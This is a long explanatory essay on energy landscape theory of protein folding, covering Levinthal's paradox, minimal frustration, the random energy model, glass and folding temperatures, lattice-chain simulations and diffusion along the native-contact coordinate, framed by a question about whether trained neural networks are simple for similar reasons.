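# Funneled energy landscapes, minimal frustration, and whether trained neural networks are simple for the same reason

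## What protein folding is and what a simple description of it would be

Protein folding is the process by which a protein, a chain of amino acids, takes on the compact three-dimensional shape in which it functions in the cell. The chain may contain thousands of atoms and can bend in an enormous number of ways. Yet many small proteins fold reliably in well under a second, and physicists can often describe the process with one or two numbers. According to energy landscape theory, which Joseph Bryngelson, Peter Wolynes and others have developed since the 1980s, folding is this simple because evolution has kept sequences whose internal forces mostly pull toward the same final shape. Artificial neural networks also have many interacting parts and result from a long process of adjustment, so one can ask whether they are simple for the same reason.

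### Chains, contacts and free energy

Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Residues come in twenty standard kinds, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. A conformation is one three-dimensional arrangement of the chain. Two residues far apart in the sequence can lie side by side in space, where they form a contact. The native state is the folded shape, with small variations, in which the protein normally works.

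*The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) lists the forces that hold this shape together, including hydrogen bonds, the close packing of atoms, attraction between opposite charges and, above all, the tendency of oily (hydrophobic) residues to gather in the interior, away from water. An unfolded protein refolds by itself, without an outside template, when an experimenter returns it to suitable salty water. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen concluded from such experiments that the native state is the state of lowest free energy. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* reviews this proposal.

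The free energy of a state combines its energy and its entropy. The energy E of the chain, averaged over the positions of the surrounding water molecules, falls as favourable contacts form. The entropy S measures how many conformations the state includes. For Ω conformations of equal energy, S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T the free energy is F = E − TS, and the state with the lower F is more populated. If the folded state's free energy is lower than the unfolded state's by ΔF, folded chains outnumber unfolded ones by a factor of exp(ΔF/kT). The quantity kT is the typical energy of thermal motion and the natural unit of energy here.

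Suppose that a protein has 10³⁰ unfolded conformations and one folded conformation. The unfolded state then has k ln 10³⁰, or about 69k, more entropy, so the folded conformation must be about 69 kT lower in energy for even half of the molecules to be folded. Folding therefore depends on whether the folded conformation's lower energy outweighs the unfolded state's higher entropy.

### Levinthal's argument

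The figure of 10³⁰ comes from an argument that the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal made in the late 1960s. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues give a deliberately conservative version in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*. They assume that each residue can take only two shapes, so a chain of 100 residues has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conformations. At one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) each, trying them all would take about 10¹⁸ seconds, or some 30 billion years. According to *Life in Phases*, measured folding times range from microseconds for small proteins to hours for large ones.

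The number of possible conformations is a rough estimate, but no reasonable correction would bring it close to the number a protein can try while folding. Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai, in *Navigating the Folding Routes* (1995), allow ten conformations per residue, which gives 10⁶⁰ for a chain of 60 residues. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, put the number at 10³⁰⁰ for 150 residues and estimated that a protein could try at most about 10⁸ of them in the few seconds that folding takes.

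Levinthal explained folding by proposing that short stretches of the chain form stable local structures first, and that these guide how the rest folds. He also doubted that the native state had to have the lowest free energy. He thought it could be any energy minimum deep enough to survive ordinary disturbances.

Bryngelson and colleagues point out that, by the same arithmetic, crystals could never form. They think the mistake is to assume that all conformations are equally likely on the way from the unfolded state to the folded one. Under that assumption, the energy landscape (the energy of the chain as a function of its conformation) is like a flat golf course with a single hole. But a chain spends more time in low-energy conformations than in high-energy ones. If the energy also falls, on average, as the conformation comes to resemble the native state, and falls by more than the random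 bumps along the way, then the landscape is a funnel and the number of possible conformations no longer matters.

The slope need not be steep. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, worked this out for a toy chain with 100 bonds. Each bond has one correct state and two incorrect ones, an incorrect state costs an extra energy U, and the bonds change independently of one another. The average time until all N bonds are correct at once is approximately

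time ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N·a), with K = 2 exp(−U/kT),

where a is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong. With no penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so Levinthal's problem is back in full. With a penalty of 2 kT, K drops to 0.27 and the numerator to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Zwanzig and colleagues let incorrect bonds correct themselves a billion times a second, and at that rate the chain reaches its perfect state in about one second. A different guess for the rate shifts the necessary penalty only slightly.

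The toy chain folds quickly because every bond has its lowest energy in the native arrangement, regardless of the state of the other bonds. This assumption may fail in a real chain, where an arrangement that brings one pair of residues into a favorable contact may force another pair into an unfavorable one.

### Frustration and spin glasses

Physicists call this kind of conflict frustration: no arrangement satisfies all the interactions at once. The standard example, which Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*, use to introduce the subject, comes from magnetism. A spin is a tiny magnet that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Put three spins at the corners of a triangle, and let each pair have energy −1 when the two point in opposite directions and +1 when they point the same way. The total energy is

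E = S₁S₂ + S₂S₃ + S₁S₃.

If all three pairs could be opposed, E would be −3. But once the first spin is up and the second down, the third has to match one of them. The lowest possible energy is therefore −1, and six of the eight possible arrangements have it (the other two, all up and all down, have +3). On a square with the same rule for neighbours, the spins can alternate up and down around the four corners, so that every neighbouring pair is opposed.

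A spin glass is a magnet in which conflicts of this sort are widespread. Some pairs of spins, at random, have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed. The system has many low-energy arrangements that are nearly equal in energy but differ throughout, and moving between them means turning many spins and breaking many satisfied interactions along the way. When the magnet cools, it gets stuck in one of these arrangements, and which one depends on its history. Ferreiro and colleagues note that, in the general case, every known method for finding the lowest-energy arrangement takes time that grows exponentially with the number of spins.

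A protein chain can have the same kind of conflict. Ferreiro and colleagues describe a single water-attracting residue with oily residues on both sides of it in the sequence. If the oily residues sink into the interior, they pull their neighbour in with them, which raises the energy. If that residue stays at the surface, a stiff enough chain keeps the oily ones there too. A random sequence has many such conflicts, and its energy landscape resembles that of a spin glass. Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have far fewer conflicts than random sequences do, a property they named minimal frustration.

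### Order parameters and the fraction of native contacts

The model for describing a system with one number also comes from magnets. In an ordinary iron magnet, the average of all the spins is near zero when they point at random and near +1 or −1 when they line up. A number that summarises the order in a system of many parts is called an order parameter.

For folding, the usual order parameter is the fraction of native contacts, Q, which is the share of residue pairs touching in the native state that also touch in a given conformation. *A Method for Assessing the Robustness of Protein Structures by Randomizing Packing* gives a simple way to calculate it. Each native contact scores 1 if its two residues are within 1.2 times their native distance, and 0 otherwise, and Q is the average score. As an invented example, a chain of twelve residues that folds back on itself like a hairpin has five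 native contacts, with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

| Native contact | Native distance | Limit (1.2 × native) | Distance now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 3–10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 4–9 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 1 |

Three of the five contacts are in place, so Q = 3/5 = 0.6. If residues 1 and 6 also touch, Q stays the same because that pair is not a native contact. In studies of model chains on a lattice, Q is often the number of native contacts instead of the fraction. For the 27-bead chains of Bryngelson and colleagues, whose most compact shapes have 28 contacts, Q runs from 0 to 28.

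Q omits nearly everything about the chain. Even with only five native contacts, there are ten ways to choose which three have formed, and a real chain can realise most such choices in many conformations. Computing Q also requires knowing the native structure, and finding that structure is a separate problem. Q measures a chain's progress toward a known structure, so the list of native contacts must be counted as part of the description.

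To get the free energy as a function of Q, one runs a long simulation, records the probability P(Q) of finding the chain at each value, and sets F(Q) = −kT ln P(Q). *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics* (Tepper, Héry and colleagues, 2026) does this for six fast-folding proteins, using a smoothed version of Q in which a contact counts for gradually less as the residues separate. Each curve has an unfolded valley somewhere between 0.3 and 0.55, a folded valley near 0.75, and a barrier of 2 to 7 kT between them.

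### What a simple description must predict

A curve with two valleys describes folding only if it correctly predicts the protein's stability, its folding rate and the structures the protein passes through at the barrier.

Stability is the easiest of these. It is the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states, and it follows from the share of time the chain spends in each. Any quantity that cleanly separates folded from unfolded conformations will give the correct stability, even if it poorly tracks what happens in between.

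The folding rate is more demanding, because it depends on the barrier. Qi and Portman (2007), in *Excluded volume, local structural cooperativity, and the polymer physics of protein folding*, write it as

rate = r₀ exp(−ΔF‡/kT),

where ΔF‡ is the height of the barrier above the unfolded valley and r₀ is a prefactor set by how fast the chain moves across the top. In their calculations for 28 small proteins the prefactor mostly varied by less than a factor of five. The barrier matters much more: with equal prefactors, a protein with a barrier of 2 kT folds about 150 times as fast as one with a barrier of 7 kT. A poorly chosen coordinate can get this height wrong in either direction. Rogal, in *Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*, gives the example of nickel freezing from its melt, where counting only the atoms already in the final crystal arrangement makes the barrier much too low, because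 the count misses a costly earlier stage in which the liquid begins to order.

Physicists call the structures at the top of the barrier the transition state. A conformation belongs to it if a chain released from there reaches the folded state before the unfolded one in about half of many runs, each with fresh random thermal motion. Rogal shows that a free-energy curve can have the right shape without its peak corresponding to these structures. Two landscapes drawn in two dimensions give exactly the same curve when projected onto one coordinate. On the first, the conformations at the peak are about equally likely to go to either valley. On the second, the peak mixes conformations already heading to one valley with others heading to the opposite one, and hardly any are in transition. Rogal therefore reserves the term reaction coordinate for a quantity that accurately captures progress from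 one state to the other, whereas an order parameter need only distinguish the states. Qi and Portman likewise hold that a complete theory of the folding mechanism must predict the structure of the transition state as well as absolute rates.

Dill and MacCallum set a stricter standard for a folding mechanism. They want an account that derives the course of folding from the sequence and solution conditions, for a broad range of proteins and in advance of the data. In 2012 they judged that the field did not have one. A curve in Q can pass all three tests for a given protein and still not meet this standard, because calculating Q requires already knowing the protein's native structure.

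### The question about trained networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The unit's output for a particular input is its activation. Training starts with largely random weights and a loss, a number that measures the network's error on its training task. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The result is a list of weights, billions of them in large networks, and a reader can learn almost nothing from the list alone about how the network reaches its answers. In proteins, evolution appears to have selected the rare sequences whose folding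 can be tracked with one or two numbers, and to have done so by keeping conflicts among their interactions low. The question is whether training selects networks whose computation could be stated, to a set accuracy, in far less space than the list of weights, and if so, whether this is because they have little internal conflict.

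## Why random chains get stuck and evolved chains fold

A real protein chain has some of the steady pull of Zwanzig's toy chain and some of the conflict of a spin glass. Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) combined the two in one model in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*. They treated the energies of the chain's conformations as random numbers with suitable statistics, rather than computing each one from the forces between atoms. The physicist Eugene Wigner had used random matrices in much the same way to describe the excited states of heavy nuclei.

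In Bryngelson and Wolynes's model, each residue has one native state and about ten others. The energy of a conformation comes from the state of each residue, from pairs of neighbours along the chain, and from pairs that are far apart in the sequence but touch in space. When a residue is not in its native state, they draw the energies of its interactions at random from a distribution with a fixed mean and spread. Native interactions of a given type all have the same energy, which is below the non-native mean.

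Both assumptions drew on earlier work. The biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō had already built models in which helices and other local structures agree with the overall fold, a condition he called consistency. Bryngelson and Wolynes adopted this as their principle of minimal frustration. They supported it with indirect evidence, arguing that if local structure and overall fold often conflicted, methods that predict helices from the sequence would fail far more often than they do. The random energies came from the physicist Bernard Derrida's random energy model, a spin glass in which the energy of every arrangement is an independent random number. The model omits nearly all the detail of the magnet, but Derrida showed that it has qualitatively the same phases as a standard spin-glass model in which every spin interacts with every other.

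### How a random chain freezes

Consider first a chain with a random sequence and no special native state, and suppose that it has Ω compact conformations. With Boltzmann's constant set to 1, so that temperature and energy have the same unit, the total entropy is S₀ = ln Ω. The energy of a conformation is a sum of many random contributions, so the energies follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE, the roughness of the landscape. The number of conformations with energy near E is roughly

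Ω(E) ≈ exp[S₀ − (E − Ē)²/2ΔE²].

The exponent equals S₀ at the mean and shrinks on either side of it. On the low side it reaches zero at

E_min = Ē − ΔE·√(2S₀).

The expected number of conformations with energy below E_min is less than one, so E_min is close to the lowest energy of a typical random chain.

The temperature determines which of these conformations the chain occupies. The probability of a single conformation is proportional to exp(−E/T). Multiplying by the number of conformations gives the total probability at energy E, which is proportional to exp[S₀ − (E − Ē)²/2ΔE² − E/T]. This is largest where the derivative of the exponent is zero, at

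E = Ē − ΔE²/T.

A colder chain therefore occupies energies further below the mean, where there are fewer conformations. Putting this energy back into the exponent of Ω(E) gives the entropy of the conformations that the chain still occupies:

S(T) = S₀ − ΔE²/2T².

As the temperature drops, this entropy shrinks, and it reaches zero at the glass temperature

Tg = ΔE/√(2S₀).

At Tg the typical energy has fallen to E_min, and the chain has no conformations with lower energy left. *Theory of Protein Folding* (Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes, 1997) calls this an entropy crisis. In a solution of identical random chains below Tg, each chain would have a definite conformation, but the conformation would differ from chain to chain.

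The chain also slows down as it approaches Tg. Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that at Tg, escaping from a low-energy conformation takes t₀·exp(S₀), where t₀ is the time a large segment of the chain takes to make one move. This is as long as trying all Ω conformations one by one, so Levinthal's problem returns, though only for compact conformations. They allow about 1.5 compact conformations per residue, which gives 4 × 10¹⁰ for 60 residues, compared with the earlier estimate of 10⁶⁰ for all conformations. Collapse therefore removes most of the search, but it also creates the roughness, because an open chain has few contacts that could conflict.

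Tg depends only on ΔE and S₀, which for a long chain depend much more on its length and composition than on the order of its residues. Shuffling a sequence should therefore barely change Tg. Physicists call such a property self-averaging. Bryngelson and colleagues compare it to the hardness of brass, which is the same in two pieces of the same alloy even though their copper and zinc atoms are arranged differently.

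### The pull toward the native state

To add the native state, let n be a conformation's similarity to it, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Bryngelson and Wolynes used the fraction of residues in their native state, but the fraction of native contacts would serve as well. All conformations with the same n form a layer, and within each layer the random energy model applies as before, with its own mean Ē(n), roughness ΔE(n) and entropy S₀(n). The free energy of a layer is its typical energy minus T times the entropy of its occupied conformations:

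F(n) = [Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/T] − T·[S₀(n) − ΔE(n)²/2T²]
= Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/2T − T·S₀(n).

Both Ē(n) and S₀(n) fall toward the native state, so energy again favours folding and entropy favours the unfolded chain. The middle term comes from roughness. In a rough layer the chain can settle into conformations well below the average energy, which lowers the layer's free energy. In the 1987 model only non-native interactions vary, so roughness is greatest far from the native state. Conflict among non-native interactions therefore slows folding and makes the folded state less stable relative to the unfolded one.

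Bryngelson and Wolynes give a set of values that they consider reasonable for a protein. With ten non-native states per residue, their free energy per residue, divided by T and leaving out a constant, becomes

f(n) = 0.2n − 2.6n² + n·ln n + (1 − n)·ln[(1 − n)/10].

The first two terms combine energy and roughness, and the last two are the entropy. The curve has valleys at n ≈ 0.16 and n ≈ 0.90. For a chain of 100 residues, the second valley is about 7T lower, and the barrier between them, at n ≈ 0.42, is about 2T above the unfolded valley. That barrier is at the low end of the 2 to 7 kT range that Tepper and colleagues found in simulations of fast-folding proteins.

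The barrier comes from the n² term. An interaction between two residues counts as native only if both are in their native states, so the energy gain is small when few residues are native, but the loss of entropy begins with the first residue. A chain whose residues act independently, like Zwanzig's, has no n² term and no barrier of this kind. Plotkin and Onuchic (2002), in *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory*, show that such a chain would also hold its native structure poorly. Barnase, a bacterial enzyme of 110 residues, is stable by about 20 kT at 300 K, or 0.18 kT per residue. If its residues were independent, each would be in its native state only 55 per cent of the time, and a typical molecule would have about 60 native residues scattered along the chain. Real proteins avoid this because their residues stabilise one another.

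The model chain is unfolded, correctly folded, frozen with the native structure favoured, or frozen in misfolded conformations, depending on the temperature, the native bias and the roughness. To fold reliably, a sequence must reach the folded phase before it freezes as it cools.

### How much lower the native state must be

This condition can be made exact. Treat the native state as a single conformation with no entropy of its own, at a depth δE below the mean energy of the compact unfolded conformations. At the folding temperature Tf its energy equals the free energy of the unfolded chain:

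Ē − δE = Ē − ΔE²/2Tf − Tf·S₀.

The mean energy cancels, which leaves δE = Tf·S₀ + ΔE²/2Tf. The definition of Tg gives ΔE² = 2S₀·Tg², so δE = S₀·(Tf + Tg²/Tf). Dividing both sides by S₀·Tg, which equals ΔE·√(S₀/2), gives

Tf/Tg + Tg/Tf = (δE/ΔE)·√(2/S₀).

The ratio Tf/Tg thus depends on how deep the native state is relative to the roughness, corrected for the number of competing conformations. δE, ΔE² and S₀ all grow in proportion to chain length, so the length cancels out.

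A random chain already has a lowest energy, at a depth of ΔE·√(2S₀) below the mean. Comparing the native state with this depth gives

δE / [ΔE·√(2S₀)] = ½·(Tf/Tg + Tg/Tf).

For Tf/Tg = 1.6 the right-hand side is ½·(1.6 + 0.625) = 1.11, so the native state needs to be only about 11 per cent deeper than the lowest energy that a random chain of the same composition would reach. Plotkin and Onuchic obtain about 10 per cent for a ratio of 1.65. An extra depth of 1 per cent gives a ratio of 1.15, and 25 per cent gives a ratio of 2.

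Such a small change has a large effect because, just above Tg, the unfolded chain's free energy hardly falls as the temperature rises. The rate at which it falls equals the entropy of the occupied conformations, which is zero at Tg. A native state slightly below E_min therefore remains more stable than the unfolded chain over a wide range of temperatures, so Tf is well above Tg.

### Six sequences on a lattice

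Simple computer models can test this. Nicholas Socci and José Onuchic simulated chains of 27 beads on a cubic lattice, and Bryngelson and colleagues analysed the results. Each bead is one of two types, A or B. Two beads that touch but aren't neighbours along the chain have energy −3 if they are the same type and −1 if they differ. The most compact conformations are 3 × 3 × 3 cubes with 28 contacts, and the native state is the cube with the lowest energy.

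The formulas can be applied to the cubes. In a random arrangement, about half of the contacts are strong, with energy −3, and the rest have energy −1, so the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1. Treating the 28 contacts as independent gives Ē = −56 and ΔE = √28 ≈ 5.3. Plotkin and Onuchic put the number of compact conformations at about 10⁵, so S₀ ≈ 11.5. The predicted glass temperature Tg is then 5.3/√23 ≈ 1.1, and the lowest energy of a random sequence should be about −56 − 25 = −81. Bryngelson and colleagues obtain a Tg of about 1.17 from the cubes, and their four random sequences have lowest energies between −76 and −82.

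In the simulations, Tf is the temperature at which the chain spends half its time in the native conformation. The practical definition of Tg is the temperature at which the average folding time reaches roughly half the length of the longest run (1.08 billion steps). The cut-off is arbitrary, but changing it by a factor of eight moves Tg by only about 10 per cent.

| Sequence | Native energy | Tf | Tg | Tf/Tg | Fastest folding time (million steps) |
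|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | −84 | 1.285 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| 004 | −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 005 | −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| 006 | −80 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 52 |
| 007 | −80 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 93 |
| 013 | −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

Sequences 005, 006, 007 and 013 are random. Sequence 004 is 005 with its thirteenth bead changed from B to A, and this one change makes all 28 native contacts strong. Sequence 002 also has only strong native contacts. As the theory predicts, Tg is nearly the same for all six sequences, while Tf rises as the native energy falls. Collapse time also hardly depends on the sequence at moderate and high temperatures, though it begins to vary near Tg.

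The formula is less accurate for Tf. With the numbers for the cubes and a native energy of −84, it gives a Tf of about 1.7, while the simulations give 1.26 to 1.285. The estimate counts only cubes as alternatives to the native state, but the simulated chain can also adopt looser conformations, which are much more numerous. The formula also cannot give a ratio below 1 for a chain's lowest-energy conformation, although the ratio is below 1 for three of the six sequences. A frozen chain still divides its time among a few conformations, so the temperature may have to fall somewhat below Tg before the chain spends half its time in the lowest-energy one.

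The last column understates the differences between sequences because it gives each one's folding time at the temperature where it folds fastest. By that measure, the slowest sequence takes only six times as long as the fastest. But sequence 013 folds fastest above Tg, where it spends less than half its time folded even after it has found the native state. To stay folded it must be colder than 0.83, where it needs more than 500 million steps to fold. Sequence 002, by contrast, is stable at temperatures where it can still move freely. Onuchic and colleagues blame most of the controversy over what makes a sequence foldable on studies that measured speed without checking whether the folded state was stable.

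The difference comes from the low-energy conformations. Bryngelson and colleagues compare an unfrustrated sequence, with 28 strong native contacts and a native energy of −84, with a frustrated one that has 24 strong and 4 weak native contacts and a native energy of −76. For the unfrustrated sequence, most conformations just above the native energy have between 18 and 26 native contacts, a count written as Q. One of them, at −78, is the native state with two contacts broken (Q = 26). The frustrated sequence has conformations just above its native energy with Q between 4 and 12. One has Q = 9 and an energy of −72, only 4 units above the native state. A chain in that conformation has to break most of its contacts before it can fold correctly.

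### The stability gap

The energy difference that matters for folding is therefore the one between native-like conformations and the lowest conformations that do not resemble the native state. Bryngelson and colleagues call this the stability gap. In the random energy model it is the difference between δE and the depth of E_min, which works out as

stability gap = Tf·S₀·(1 − Tg/Tf)².

It is zero when Tf equals Tg and grows as the two temperatures separate. Plotkin and Onuchic estimate it at about 10 kT, or 25 kilojoules per mole, using values they consider typical of a protein.

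The gap between the native conformation and the single next-lowest one is a different quantity, and it can be small without hurting folding. The next-lowest conformation of a good folder is usually native-like, as with the lattice conformation at −78, so a chain that moves into it has not misfolded. Real folded proteins constantly shift among slightly different structures of this kind, which the biophysicist Hans Frauenfelder and his collaborators called substates.

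The two gaps were easy to confuse because some lattice studies calculated energies only for maximally compact conformations, which for a 27-bead chain are cubes. Breaking a few of a cube's contacts makes it no longer a cube, so these studies left out the conformations closest to the native state. The cube with the second-lowest energy is often quite unlike the one with the lowest, and the gap between them tends to increase with the stability gap. This may explain why Andrej Šali and colleagues found, in a survey of two hundred random 27-bead sequences, that those with a large gap tended to fold fast. In a later simulation study, Dmitri Klimov and Devarajan Thirumalai found no correlation between stability and the gap to the first excited state.

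A low native energy is not enough either. Onuchic and colleagues report that the best sequences with two types of bead reach a Tf/Tg of about 1.3. Replacing some of the beads with a third type left the native energy unchanged, but other compact conformations lost some of their strong contacts and rose in energy. This widened the stability gap and so raised Tf, while the weaker non-native contacts lowered Tg. The ratio rose to 1.6. *Diffusive Dynamics of the Reaction Coordinate for Protein Folding Funnels* (Socci, Onuchic and Wolynes, 1996) reports a Tf of 1.509 and a Tg of roughly 1 for a chain with three types of bead, a similar ratio of about 1.5.

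Later work often summarises the criterion in one number. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* (2020) treats Tf/Tg as proportional to a Z-score (δE/ΔE in the notation above), the number of standard deviations by which the native energy lies below the average energy of the alternatives. The proportionality is only approximate, because it drops the term Tg/Tf from the left-hand side of the formula. When Tf/Tg is 1.6, the dropped term is 0.625, so the approximation would give 2.2 instead. It still ranks sequences of the same length and similar entropy correctly.

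### What the model leaves out

The model's boldest assumption is that different conformations have independent energies, however similar they are. But two conformations that share nine tenths of their contacts must have similar energies, since they get most of their energy from the same pairs of residues. Bryngelson and Wolynes defended the assumption by arguing that changing the state of one residue moves whole sections of the chain into new surroundings. They also expected freezing to be more gradual in a theory that included correlations between pairs of conformations. Socci and colleagues call the uncorrelated landscape a caricature, because a real chain can escape from a trap by loosening one region at a time.

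*Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels* (Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, 1997) adds such correlations and one state of particularly low energy. The model chain still has both a folding transition and a glass transition. According to Onuchic and colleagues, correlations reduce the logarithm of the number of separate low-energy basins by 70 per cent, which makes the search much easier, but they hardly change Tg for a given roughness.

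Calculations that start with random forces between residues, rather than random energies for whole conformations, also support the random energy model. Eugene Shakhnovich and Alexander Gutin used them to show that a random chain collapses first and then freezes much as in that model. But if the chain is very flexible and has only two types of residue, the types tend to separate from each other, like oil and water, before the chain can freeze. A model with two types of bead can therefore be a poor guide to proteins, which have twenty types of residue.

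Besides omitting correlations, the derivation treats interaction energies as constant. But the attraction between oily residues in water changes with temperature, so heating a sample changes both ΔE and δE. The theory also describes progress toward the native state with one number, although the chain's compactness and the amount of helix can vary separately.

Finally, we cannot tell from energies alone whether a chain can get from one conformation to another. A chain cannot pass through itself, so two similar conformations may have an enormous barrier between them. Peter Leopold, Mauricio Montal and Onuchic simulated two model sequences to study this. One folded quickly, and its lowest-energy conformation had many accessible routes to other low-energy conformations. The other sequence's lowest-energy conformation had few such routes, and the chain failed to find it in several long runs.

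### Estimates for real proteins

Researchers can't determine Tf/Tg as directly for a real protein as for a lattice chain. Tf is easy to measure, but a protein that folds well does so at a temperature far above its glass temperature, so they have to infer Tg from the behaviour of unfolded chains.

Wolynes and colleagues describe how Onuchic and others estimated the ratio of Tf to Tg for a helical protein of 60 residues in 1995. They first estimated the entropy of the collapsed but unfolded chain. Such a chain already contains some helix, and residues in a helix have little freedom, so they could estimate the remaining entropy from the measured amount of helix. It was only slightly larger than that of a 27-bead lattice chain. They used this entropy and the thermodynamics at Tf to estimate the overall slope of the energy, and the speed of motions in collapsed, unfolded proteins to estimate the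 roughness. They then calculated Tg from the roughness and the entropy. The ratio was 1.6, the same as for the lattice chain with three types of bead.

Plotkin and Onuchic make a similar estimate from α-lactalbumin, a milk protein of 123 residues. In its collapsed, unfolded state, rearrangements take between a thousandth of a second and ten seconds, while comparable motions in an open chain take about a nanosecond. They assume that roughness slows the chain by a factor of exp(S₀·Tg²/Tf²), which gives

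Tf/Tg = √[S₀ / ln(slowdown)].

For an entropy of 50 and a slowdown of one million, Tf/Tg is √(50/13.8) = 1.9. Plausible values give estimates of 1.4 to 1.9. Since α-lactalbumin has a Tf of about 340 K, its Tg would lie between 180 and 240 K.

Correlations matter most here. If a chain can leave a trap in small steps, a given roughness slows it less, so the observed slowness implies a rougher landscape, and therefore a higher Tg, than the uncorrelated model suggests. With correlations included, Plotkin and Onuchic find a ratio of only about 1.1 for an entropy of 50, and 1.4 for an entropy of 100. They think the true value probably lies between the correlated and uncorrelated estimates, because interactions that need three or more residues to come together make the landscape more rugged and move the estimate back toward the uncorrelated one. So 1.6 is a plausible middle value, but it depends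 on uncertain entropies and on an assumed link between roughness and speed.

More direct evidence comes from legumin, a seed storage protein. Onuchic and colleagues discuss heat measurements on a dense, moist sample, in which the native protein unfolded at about 410 K. The unfolded protein could not refold in bulk, and on cooling it turned into a glass at about 320 K, which gives a Tf/Tg ratio of 1.3. They think this is probably too low for single molecules in water, because the theory suggests that a bulk sample freezes at a higher temperature than a single collapsed chain. Because the sample was a mass of tangled chains, the measurements give little information about the exact ratio for one molecule, but they support the prediction that Tf exceeds Tg.

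Whether a random chain gets stuck at body temperature depends on Tg. If Tg is near 200 K, the chain does not freeze. It wanders among many conformations, none stable enough to serve as a working structure. If Tg is closer to 300 K, the chain does settle, but slowly and into an unpredictable conformation. Plotkin and Onuchic estimate that a sequence of 60 to 80 residues without a native bias would have between 300 and 10,000 separate basins at its glass temperature. If each molecule fell into one of them at random, only about one in a thousand would end up in the shape that works, and the cell would have to break down the rest.

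## How a funnel reduces folding to movement along one coordinate

A sequence with a strong native bias avoids most of these traps, but its chain still has a vast number of conformations at every stage of folding. Q leaves out nearly all the differences among them. We can still use it to predict how fast the chain folds if conformations with the same Q have similar energies, the chain moves among them much faster than it folds, and it visits so many that no single one has much effect on the folding rate.

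### Why the details average out

Suppose that every native contact lowers the energy by the same amount and other contacts contribute nothing. The energy then depends only on how many native contacts have formed, which Q measures. Nymeyer, García and Onuchic (1998) point out in *Folding funnels and frustration in off-lattice minimalist protein landscapes* that two conformations with the same Q then have similar energies, even if their native parts are completely different. In a chain with 28 native contacts, there are about 40 million ways to choose 14 of them. The geometry of the chain rules out many of these choices, but the rest all have the same energy.

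Low frustration alone does not guarantee this, because the native contacts must also be about equally strong. If three contacts supplied most of the energy, a conformation that had them would be far more stable than one with the same Q that lacked them, even if no interactions conflicted.

In a more realistic chain, non-native contacts spread the energies at each Q around their mean, with standard deviation ΔE. This spread matters little while the chain visits many conformations, because the deviations largely cancel. The number of conformations it visits is exp(S), where S = S₀ − ΔE²/2T² (with Boltzmann's constant again set to 1). Socci and colleagues measured S₀ and ΔE² for the collapsed states of their 27-bead chain with three types of bead. At the folding temperature of 1.509, S₀ was around 20 and ΔE² was 51, so S is about 9 and the chain visits several thousand conformations. At a temperature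 of 1.1, slightly above Tg, S₀ was around 12 and ΔE² was 22, so S is about 3 and the chain visits only some 20. Removing one conformation can change an average over 20 far more than an average over several thousand.

How quickly the chain loses all trace of its starting conformation also matters. If this happens before Q has changed much, the chain occupies the conformations at each Q in their equilibrium proportions. A free energy F(Q) and a rate of movement along Q are then enough to describe the whole layer. Bryngelson and colleagues conclude that the folding time should not depend on which unfolded conformation the chain starts from, and that most mutations should change it only slightly.

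### Diffusion along Q

Imagine many copies of the chain, and let P(Q, t) be the share of them that have a given Q at time t. Random thermal motion makes and breaks contacts in each copy, while the free energy pulls Q toward lower values of F. If Q changes in small steps, and each step depends only on the current Q, then P follows a diffusion equation:

∂P/∂t = ∂/∂Q { D(Q)·[∂P/∂Q + (P/T)·∂F/∂Q] }.

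The ∂P/∂Q term describes how copies spread from crowded values of Q to emptier ones, and the ∂F/∂Q term describes how they drift down the free-energy curve. The diffusion coefficient D(Q) sets the speed of both. When P is proportional to exp(−F/T), the two terms cancel and P stops changing, so the equation gives the correct equilibrium for any D.

The equation also gives the average time to go from the unfolded valley, Q_u, to the folded one, Q_f:

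τ = ∫ dQ ∫ dQ′ exp{[F(Q) − F(Q′)]/T} / D(Q),

where Q runs from Q_u to Q_f, and Q′ runs from 0 to Q. The chain has to pass every Q on the way, and Q′ covers the values it can fall back to. The exponential is largest when Q is at the top of the barrier and Q′ is in the unfolded valley. If the barrier is high enough, these two regions supply almost the whole integral. Replacing them with parabolas of curvature a (valley) and b (barrier) turns both integrals into Gaussian ones, with the result

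τ ≈ [2πT / (D·√(ab))]·exp(ΔF‡/T).

This is a version of a formula that Hendrik Kramers published in 1940. It matches Qi and Portman's expression for the folding rate, with the prefactor r₀ equal to D·√(ab)/2πT. Without a barrier, only the double integral applies, and the folding time depends mainly on the region where D is smallest. Even with a barrier, the slowest point can lie away from the barrier's top if D varies strongly with Q.

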